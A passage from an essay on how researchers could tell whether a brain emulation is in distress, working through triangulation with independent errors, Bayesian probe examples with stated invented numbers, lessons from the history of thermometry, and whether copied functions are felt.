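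A challenge of this kind could test for the faults that hide distress. The organisers could build something like the two-step circuit and score contestants on whether they get its internal state right as well as the movement. They could also include a slow chemical signal that leaves no trace in the wiring, and see which methods detect that something is missing.

However, virtual tissue contains only the mechanisms that its makers thought of. If an undiscovered peptide matters for pain, every contestant can get a perfect score and still build an emulated mouse without it. Collins's objection to test pulses applies here too, since a critic can always ask whether the artificial brain resembles a real one. A high score is also evidence about a method in general, and does not show that the method worked on a particular mouse, whose tissue may have been damaged before the scan. Finally, the organisers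 know every connection in their circuits, but they do not know whether any state of those circuits is felt. They can check whether a contestant has recovered a state that they labelled "pain", but not whether the label is correct.

### Why independent errors matter

Triangulation means checking a conclusion with several methods that do not share the same sources of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which biologists saw the same pattern of dots in cells under light, electron and acoustic microscopes. These microscopes work and fail in such different ways that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

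The tail-pinch example shows how much depends on this. After the emulated rat stayed silent, there was a 0.4 probability that its output was blocked and a 0.6 probability that its affect was missing. Suppose the experimenter now checks the emulated affective circuits with a neural probe, which fires in 80 per cent of emulations with blocked output and in 10 per cent of those with missing affect (these numbers are invented too). If it fires, the probability that the output is blocked is

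$\dfrac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \dfrac{0.32}{0.38} \approx 0.84.$

But those rates may come from living rats, and the probe may depend on the doubtful parts of the emulation. If the modeller was wrong about the effects of neuromodulators, a distressed emulation may lack the usual pattern and an undistressed one may produce something like it. Suppose the probe therefore fires in 50 per cent of cases of blocked output and 30 per cent of cases of missing affect in this emulation. The same calculation then gives 0.20 divided by 0.38, or 0.53.

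| Errors of the probe | Fires if output is blocked | Fires if affect is missing | Probability of blocked output if it fires | If it does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the doubtful circuits | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Shared with the doubtful circuits | 50% | 30% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| An even chance of either | 65% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.23 |

An experimenter who wrongly assumed independence would arrive at 0.84 instead of the correct 0.53. An experimenter who was unsure whether independence held should use the last row, which averages the two sets of rates.

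Adding probes helps only if their errors are also independent of one another. A second probe with rates of 80 and 10 per cent and independent errors would raise 0.84 to 0.98, but one that fired whenever the first did would leave it at 0.84, however many times the experimenter repeated the test.

Independent checks on an emulation are hard to find, because the same modelling choices apply to the whole brain, so two probes in different regions can fail for the same reason. Comparing receptor numbers in the model with those in tissue from living rats is a more independent check, because it does not involve running the emulation. A forecast by another team that has built its own model from the same scan is also more independent, though an error in the scan would affect both models.

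Modellers can also look for shared errors directly. They could take isolated emulated parts, or virtual tissue like that in the Challenge, introduce one fault at a time, and record which measures go wrong together. If a missing peptide silenced both the probe and the squeal, modellers could not use the probe to find out why an emulation without that peptide was silent.

### Agreement on a mistake

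Several measures can agree because they are all wrong in the same way. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel discusses a scale on which volunteers rate how clearly they saw a picture. The ratings rise and fall with the volunteers' accuracy, which seems to support both as measures of consciousness. But both might depend on how sharp and intense the picture looked, and a person can be fully conscious of something blurred. Similarly, a racing heart, a pattern in the amygdala and an emulated person's rating might all follow arousal, and so all indicate distress in someone who was thrilled.

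Agreement between methods also settled a dispute about very high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics thought his figures were far too high. NYU's notes quote Chang's judgement that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". The critics were much nearer the truth, but their methods could also have agreed because they shared the same error.

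The study of steam is a closer parallel for emulation. Investigators found that steam had a constant temperature, but John Aitken showed around 1880 that this depended on dust. Steam in dust-free air can cool well below the usual temperature before it turns to water. Nobody had noticed because air on Earth is nearly always dusty. Every marker of distress that researchers have calibrated, in people, mice or cats, comes from a living brain with a body and a blood supply. An emulation may lack some condition that all those animals share and that nobody has thought to vary. The fifth stage is the first that could reveal such a gap, because no earlier stage involves a whole emulation.

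### The cost of early errors

Early mistakes about temperature did little harm. De Luc's experiment inconvenienced him for a month, and people kept cooking and heating their homes while thermometers gave different readings. Iteration was also slow. The physician Sanctorius was using snow and a candle flame as fixed points in about 1600, and Regnault did not publish his comparisons until 1847.

If modellers used a bad marker for a long time, they could miss distress in every emulation they ran. Correcting the marker later would help future emulations but not those already harmed. The order of the stages limits this risk, because most early mistakes would involve consenting people, existing recordings and pieces of tissue that are probably too small to feel anything. The risk rises sharply at the fifth stage. Before each run, the modellers should be able to name two explanations that the run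 would distinguish, and they should pause it as soon as it has done so. They should also keep treating an old marker as an alarm until they understand why it disagrees with the new one, just as investigators of temperature kept trusting touch in ordinary cases.

### Whether a copied function is felt

Even if every stage succeeded, the procedure would show only that an emulation's internal states work like those of a distressed animal. It would not test the assumption that states that work the same way also feel the same. A person can check a thermometer against how warm the same water feels, but nobody can compare how a pain feels in a living brain with how it feels in an emulation.

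Proponents of emulation often take the assumption for granted. Linssen and Koene write that a running simulation of a brain would experience sensations, and they set aside the debate about consciousness as outside their scope. The Carboncopies Foundation does worry that a medical emulation might be a "philosophical zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, though none of the scores in the Challenge could detect one.

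Chalmers's dancing qualia argument gives a reason to accept the assumption for exact copies, but it is a philosophical argument that probes can't strengthen. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that copied functions are felt, and that otherwise an emulation feels nothing. The 0.84 probability that the silent rat is in distress then falls to 0.59. More probes with independent errors could raise it towards 0.7 but no higher, because each would give the same reading whether or not the copied state was felt. Asking an emulated person wouldn't help either, since an exact copy of someone in pain would say that it hurt even if it felt nothing.
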